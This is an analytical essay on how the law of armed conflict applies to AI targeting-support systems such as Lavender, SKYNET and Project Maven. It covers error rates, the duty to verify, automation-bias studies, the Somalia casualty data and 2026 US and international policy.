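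The claim that SKYNET killed thousands is much weaker. No strike is known to have rested on its score alone, and the slides label their findings preliminary. Estimates of everyone killed by drones since 2004 ranged from 2,500 to 4,000, so the United States cannot have attacked all 99,000 people. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* cites Martin Robbins of The Guardian, who questioned whether and how the program's results were used in targeting. According to the article, analysts more likely used such results as one source among several. A lawsuit by Bilal Abdul Kareem, a New Yorker whose lawyer said the United States was trying to kill him, might have revealed more, but a judge dismissed it after the government invoked state secrets.

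### Scores as evidence about one person

Soldiers have always identified their enemies by probability. Wolf observes that even a uniform is a proxy feature, because a soldier is a lawful target for belonging to the enemy's forces, and the uniform only makes that membership very likely. Informants lie, and observers misread what they see. According to Just Security, the law of war gives no particular reason to treat a program like SKYNET as inherently different from these other fallible sources. On this view, a score is evidence, and the important questions are how reliable it is and how much weight a commander gives it.

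That is sound but demanding, because the military would have to know the list error at the cut-off it is using, among the people it is screening, measured against the legal definition of a target. Wolf suggests that a military establish the error rate as its first precaution when choosing features. He also describes how an old result can mislead. If all the militants in the training data come from one ethnic group and the civilians from another, the software may learn to treat ethnicity as a sign of militancy and then flag civilians who belong to the first group.

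Bad records could distort both the scores and any test of them, so Human Rights Watch's 2024 criticism of the data behind Israel's tools matters even if the software worked as designed. In *To Shoot, or Not to Shoot*, a commentary on the revised American manual, Leins and Durham worry that commanders may be unable to question data that companies supply or that someone has tampered with.

Other scholars doubt that statistics about a group can settle a question about one of its members. Shehabi and Lubin (2024), in *Algorithms of War*, object that decision-makers at best partly understand the correlations that produce the output of Israel's systems. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, argues that software can find correlations but cannot establish causes. The paper adds that deciding whether someone is directly participating in hostilities requires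 a judgement about that person's acts and intentions, which no number can replace.

Causation is a poor basis for this objection, because a uniform is good evidence that its wearer is a soldier even though it does not cause him to be one. The point about individuals is stronger. Suppose an attacker knows only that nine of the ten men in a building are fighters. Each man is 90% likely to be a fighter, but the attacker has no information that distinguishes the fighters from the tenth man. A witness who saw one of them fire a rifle may also be only 90% reliable, but her report is about that man, and the attacker can test it by asking where she stood and what she saw.

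A score built from phone records lies between these cases. It uses the man's own calls and journeys, but a courier, a taxi driver and a journalist may have similar records. The score can still go in his file, but this overlap is a reason to look for evidence that would distinguish a militant from the civilians who resemble him. A second program trained on the same phone data would not provide that evidence. Andersin reaches a similar position, accepting that the output can inform a decision but requiring the user to make a separate legal assessment of the person's status. Facial recognition does not remove that need, because it can confirm who a man is without showing whether attacking him is lawful.

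A score's usefulness also depends on the kind of doubt. Months of phone records may be fair evidence that someone belongs to a group. They are weaker evidence of a continuous combat function, since a group's accountant may call the same people as its bomb-makers. They are weaker still as evidence of direct participation, because a pattern from last month cannot show what that person is doing now. Just Security warns that relying on such data could replace a test of conduct with a test of association. Civilians would then struggle to protect themselves, because they could not know which ordinary habits might mark them as targets.

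### Certainty that varies with the target

A further group of scholars lets the required certainty vary with the circumstances. Schmitt and Schauss describe two such proposals before offering their own. Geoffrey Corn borrows from American case law on the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and arrests by requiring more evidence for more serious intrusions. He proposes similar steps for attacks:

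- "reasonable suspicion" for conventional military personnel and equipment
- "probable cause" for objects that normally have a civilian use
- a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, for civilians taking a direct part in hostilities
- something like "clear and convincing" proof for unconventional targets away from active hostilities

Corn's scale uses terms that lawyers already know how to argue about. But a preponderance, expressed as a number, is anything above 50%, so a reliable score of 51% would be enough to justify attacking a civilian suspected of direct participation in hostilities. That leaves little of the presumption of civilian status, unless the duty to verify requires the attacker to keep looking for evidence.

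Adil Haque sets the minimum at "reasonable belief", which has two parts. The evidence that a person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that he is not, and it must be substantial enough to justify forming any belief instead of suspending judgement. The second part is especially useful for assessing scores, because a program might give a man a high probability of being a militant based on a few phone records, which may be too little evidence to justify a belief.

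Above that minimum, Haque demands more certainty as the suspect's military importance falls, because he holds that killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to stop someone who may kill. Reasonable belief might justify attacking a suspected insurgent leader if waiting for better information is not feasible, but attacking a suspected member who does only minor administrative work might require near-certainty. Lavender was reportedly used in the opposite way, with the most junior suspects getting the least individual scrutiny.

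Schmitt and Schauss reject Haque's reliance on moral philosophy and Corn's fixed tiers. They compare what an attack is expected to gain with the harm it would do if the target turned out to be protected. In their framework an attack is lawful if:

value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it

The probability of achieving the effect is the chance that the attacker has identified the target correctly, multiplied by the chance that the attack kills him and by the degree to which his death would bring about the desired effect. Killing a commander may achieve little if a capable deputy takes over the next day. The probability of unintended harm is the chance of misidentification multiplied by the chance that the attack kills.

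For a person, the chance of being killed is usually the same whether he is a fighter or a civilian, so it cancels out. If p is the probability of correct identification, V the value of the effect, n the link between the death and that effect, and H the value of the harm from killing a civilian by mistake, the test becomes:

p ÷ (1 − p) > H ÷ (V × n)

At 90% certainty, the odds that the target is a fighter are 9 to 1, so the attack passes the test if the harm of mistakenly killing a civilian counts for less than nine times the expected gain from killing a fighter. If killing a junior fighter is worth only a twentieth of that harm, the attacker needs to be more than 95% certain. The score of 80 gives odds of only 4 to 1, which would not be enough.

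Schmitt and Schauss present the formula as a way of thinking about uncertainty and warn against using it mechanically, since nobody can measure these values. The formula explains well why a single cut-off for commanders and junior members makes little sense. Its weakness is that when the expected gain is ten times the harm, it permits an attack at only about 9% certainty, even though the person is then very probably a civilian. Schmitt and Schauss accept that a valuable enough target may justify an attack despite a significant likelihood of misidentification. But the test under Article 50(1) is whether a person's status is in doubt, and his supposed importance is not evidence that he is a fighter. Haque's minimum avoids this result because it requires a reasonable belief however large the military gain.

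### Whether a tolerated 10% error is unlawful

No treaty sets a maximum error rate, and an attack does not become unlawful merely because the victim proves to have been a civilian. But deciding that 90% accuracy is good enough still has legal consequences, and Klonowska (2024), in *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza*, calls the decision to rely on it "technical" but legally crucial. Klonowska surveyed experts' responses to the reports about Lavender and Gospel and found that they had largely neglected the engineers who make such choices. Engineers also decide whose data carry the label "Hamas operative".

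At the reported error rate of 10 percent, a commander who approved all 37,000 names would expect about 3,700 to be wrong, without knowing which. Attacking the people on the list would differ from deliberately attacking civilians, because each attack would be aimed at a suspected militant. But the presumption of civilian status applies to each person, and a commander cannot use an average across the list to establish that the doubt about any one of them is small enough.

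The ban on indiscriminate attacks covers methods that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military target. Wolf thinks using a system with an "extremely high" error rate may be indiscriminate if human reviewers do not correct the errors, but he gives no figure. Attacking everyone on a list like SKYNET's, with an error rate of 99.5%, would surely be indiscriminate. An error rate of 10% probably would not make an attack indiscriminate by itself, since nine in ten of the people selected would be lawful targets. The presumption should rule out an attack well before the error rate becomes extreme, because once a flagged person is more likely than not a civilian, the evidence favours protecting him.

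With a 10% error, the duty to verify is the more demanding rule. Wolf considers a precaution feasible, and therefore required, if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military cost. Halving a 10% error on a list of 37,000 would take 1,850 misidentified people off it, while halving a 1% error would take off only 185, so a higher known error makes it harder to justify skipping a further check. Wolf also notes that software need not make more mistakes than people do, so a 10% error might be an improvement, but the published accounts of Lavender give no comparable figure for human analysts. Even if the software did make fewer mistakes, that would not excuse skipping a check that could find the remaining ones. A 10% chance of error may be tolerable when a suspected rocket crew is about to fire, but it is much harder to defend when the target is a junior suspect asleep at home.

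## Whether human approval of an AI recommendation meets the duty to verify

### What "everything feasible" requires

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do "everything feasible to verify" that their targets are lawful. Wolf thinks this duty is probably also customary law in every kind of armed conflict, in which case it binds the United States and Israel too. For those two states, the duty to verify may be a firmer basis for judging targeting software than the presumption of civilian status, because lawyers still dispute the presumption's place in customary law.

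The duty to verify extends beyond the officer who gives final approval. Wolf divides targeting into stages: deciding which groups are lawful targets, choosing a method and features for recognising their members, classifying individuals, and finding them. He argues that attackers must take feasible precautions at every stage, because a mistake at any of them can kill a civilian. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal on NATO's 1999 bombing also read the duty broadly, holding that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence on targets and have their forces use available technical means to identify them. In that campaign, bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for another building.

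States usually take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military circumstances. How much the military circumstances count is less clear. Wolf's test weighs a precaution's benefit to civilians against its military drawbacks, including delay, extra staff, danger to troops and missed targets. The word "everything" also supports a stricter reading, under which an attacker must make every check the situation allows, and such drawbacks matter only when they make a check impractical.

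Wolf's reading lets planners compare precautions, but lives and delay have no common unit, and a commander in a hurry can call any delay a serious burden. The two readings lead to different conclusions mainly about checks that take little time or effort but would save few people. They would probably lead to the same conclusion about a junior suspect asleep at home whose name comes from a list with a 10% error rate.

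### What a check can detect

CNN reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. He was describing who decides, but the duty to verify concerns what that person does to find out whether the target is lawful. The law sets no minimum time for this review. Five seconds may be enough if the reviewer sees a decisive fact, but even an hour may not help someone who sees only a name and a score.

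Wolf's "detection rate", the share of wrongly flagged people whom the reviewer catches, is a better measure of review than the time spent on it. Suppose that 10 of 100 flagged people are civilians and that the reviewer never rejects a real target. If the reviewer catches five of the civilians, the other five make up 5.3% of the 95 people still on the list. If the reviewer catches nine, the one left is 1.1% of 91. On a list of 37,000 with the same initial error, even a detection rate of 90% would leave 370 civilians.

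The number of names that reviewers reject does not measure how well they detect civilians. If 10% of the people on a list were civilians and a reviewer tossed a coin for each name, the reviewer would reject about half of the civilians and half of the militants, and about 10% of the people left on the list would still be civilians.

Wolf describes two ways to catch a mistake. In a "plausibility test", the reviewer checks whether some of the data behind the recommendation looks right. How well this works probably depends on the reviewer's training, working hours and available time, and on how understandable the software is. The reviewer can also check a feature that the software did not use. Lavender's operators reportedly did this when they confirmed that a target was male, but checking sex alone catches almost no misidentified men. The most common error the officers described was that another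 man had a militant's phone, and a reviewer would have to establish who was currently using the phone to catch it.

Doing 37,000 reviews at the reported 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or five working weeks for one person. If each review took an hour, 100 analysts would need a little over nine weeks. If the longer review caught half of the 3,700 misidentified people, it would take about 20 hours of work for each misidentified person removed from the list. It would also have a military disadvantage if reviewers wrongly rejected 5% of the real targets, because some 1,700 militants would come off the list. Even so, for attacks that can wait, it is hard to see how a military could call such a review infeasible.

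### Evidence on automation bias

These calculations hold only if reviewers judge for themselves. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told Democracy Now! that people are "prone to just accepting recommendations" from algorithms without corroborating them. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias and have measured it in experiments.

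In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to mention, while students without it noticed 97% of those events. Students with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted the aid.

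*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested a task closer to targeting. Participants saw a quick series of photographs marked as enemy or ally, then had to classify an unmarked one from memory. A robot gave them random advice, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the advice contradicted their answer, they changed it in most cases. Their answers were right about 70% of the time before the advice and about 50% afterwards.

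None of these participants was a trained analyst with a target file, and their memory of a briefly shown photograph gave them little basis for rejecting a second opinion. The advice was also random, whereas some deference makes sense when a list is right nine times in ten. The experiments show that having a person review a recommendation does not guarantee an independent judgement, but they can't be used to estimate how often any military's reviewers would catch errors. The Israeli officers whom Schwarz interviewed described analysts who distrusted the scores, so deference is not inevitable.

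Training and procedure may help. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues used mock criminal cases and found that wrong advice harmed people's judgments more when they saw it before forming their own view. A military could therefore have analysts assess a file before they see the score. However, most of Holbrook's participants still deferred to the AI after making their own judgment first.

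### When earlier verification is enough

A short final check may be enough if someone has already verified the target properly. Wolf notes that Israel and others make this argument, pointing to the wider process around the software. The Israeli military says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. If they did, the last officer may only need to confirm that nothing has changed, and 20 seconds could be enough for that.

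This is a good reply in law, since the duty covers the whole process and does not prescribe who must do the checking. Whether it is true of a particular strike is a factual matter, and a directive cannot settle it. An analyst who opens a file because of a high score and rereads the phone records that produced the score has not verified much independently. To show that the earlier work took place, a military would need records made at the time, including:

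- what evidence the analyst examined, and which of it the software had not used;
- when the analyst reached a conclusion, and whether that was before or after seeing the score;
- why the analyst thought the person was a lawful target, and on which legal ground;
- which names analysts rejected at that cut-off, and for what reasons.

An auditor could also measure the detection rate directly by mixing the files of known civilians into the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject.

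Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the United States selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, ten times what it could process before it had its current software. That averages about one target every 86 seconds. This speed alone does not prove that nobody verified the targets, because analysts work in parallel and may have prepared many of the files months earlier.

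Human review can also fail when the intelligence is outdated. A strike in the Iran war hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to a preliminary military assessment described in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, intelligence maps did not show that the building had been converted from military to civilian use. The article adds that the school was placed on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials blamed human error, not new technology. Later reporting cited by Just Security indicated that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. A quick final check that relied on the same maps would not have caught the mistake.

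### Project Maven in Somalia

Supporters of AI targeting say it makes attacks more accurate, which would leave reviewers fewer errors to catch. Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, tested this claim against the early use of Project Maven. This Pentagon programme uses computer vision to pick out people and vehicles in surveillance footage. American forces began using Maven at a base in Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026).

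The study compares Airwars's records of alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

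Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 19 of the 79 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. Maven could still have caused the increase in strikes, since one of its aims was to find more targets faster.

But the comparison cannot isolate Maven's effect. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there no longer required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be unharmed, and lower-ranking commanders could approve them. Either change could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. The study has no comparison group, such as a similar conflict without Maven, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The investigation itself, as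 quoted in Bot Mutiny, describes drawing significant conclusions about AI's role as "nigh impossible".

The study supports only the conclusion that there is no public evidence that Maven made these strikes safer for civilians. Palantir, which makes the current Maven software, replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

One case in Shabibi's account bears more directly on verification. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. He said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press, a claim the US military rejected. Computer vision of this kind can detect a vehicle near a raid, but it does not show who is inside. The commander had to verify that, in much more urgent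 circumstances than a planned strike on a home.

### What states and humanitarian bodies want

The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) says that instead of making battlefields safer for civilians, AI technologies used in war "often increase risks and cause significant harm". The ICRC wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people, but it has not sought a similar ban on AI decision-support systems. It holds that these systems may support human judgement about the use of force but must not replace it. This position fits the duty to verify well, but it leaves open how to tell human judgement supported by AI from automatic approval of an AI recommendation.

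States have mostly produced non-binding texts. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have each issued a document, and in December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI in general.

| Text | Support |
|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China |
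| US Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states by late 2024 |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States but not China |
| General Assembly resolution 79/239, December 2024 | 159 in favour, 2 against (Russia and North Korea), 5 abstentions |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending, without the United States or China |

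The Political Declaration comes closest to addressing the reviewing officer's problem. States that endorse it agree to train the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. They also agree to test systems and to use methods and data sources that their own defence personnel can audit. The General Assembly's resolution affirms that international humanitarian law applies throughout an AI system's life, and a follow-up in 2025 arranged informal talks in Geneva for 2026.

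The Declaration, the Hague and Seoul texts and the 2024 resolution contain no rule on doubt about a person's status. They refer to international humanitarian law only in general terms, and so do not change Article 50(1). Reuters's account of the A Coruña principles mentions human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training, but no such rule. These texts give an officer who is still unsure after reviewing a file no guidance on whether to stop.

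The UN talks on autonomous weapons are unlikely to fill the gap. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, they exclude target identification systems such as Maven because the working definition covers only systems that both select and strike a target. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) urges each state to set out in its doctrine how it will maintain civilian protection when it uses AI in attacks. Doctrine would be a sensible place for a rule on doubt because it can specify what evidence a reviewer needs and who decides uncertain cases.

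### American policy in 2026

The Pentagon has lost many of the staff who knew how to look for civilians. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) draws on an unreleased official report about the department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The center shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. The civilian-harm team at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, went from ten people to one. The department also abandoned a database for tracking civilian harm.

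Another cut affects verification more directly. Senators complained that the department had removed civilian-harm specialists from the teams that develop targets, according to the Office of Senator Luján's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on civilian harm war in Iran* (2026).

The center has been building an AI assistant to analyse data about civilians near military operations. In one Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time for such assessments by 97%. A defence official told The Intercept that a related tool built on Maven gave civilians a "better layer of protection". That may be true, but the 97% figure does not show whether the faster assessments missed more civilians.

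The cuts show a problem with judging feasibility by weighing a check's benefits against its military disadvantages. With fewer analysts, each further check delays more strikes, so the military disadvantage grows. A government could then reduce its legal duty by dismissing the people who carry it out. The Yugoslavia committee's view avoids this result, because a commander who must set up an effective intelligence system cannot use its absence as an excuse. A shortage of analysts caused by war should excuse limited verification more readily than a shortage caused by a ministry's own choices.

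Several U.S. senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026. According to Just Security, nearly all of the bills require some form of human control, but none specifies how much time, information or independence a reviewer needs. Three provisions would still help with verification. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a human for further review, the closest any of the bills comes to a rule for cases of doubt. Adam Schiff's would require operators to assess whether outputs comply with international law, and Mark Kelly's would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions.

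Rules on AI targeting are most likely to become law through the annual defence bill. The Senate's version would require that commanders can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over AI used in targeting, and would provide for training staff to question its outputs. The House's version would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to software that supports or recommends decisions on the use of force. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". In July both chambers still had to pass their versions and agree on a common text, a process that usually ends with votes in December or January.

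Lawmakers can also demand answers without passing a new law. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists questions for Pentagon officials about the use of AI in targeting and the safeguards against civilian harm. For the duty to verify, the most useful information would be the reviewers' detection rate and the records behind it. But after the first strikes on Iran, Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that he did not know whether a person always approved strikes and was "not looking for detail like that."
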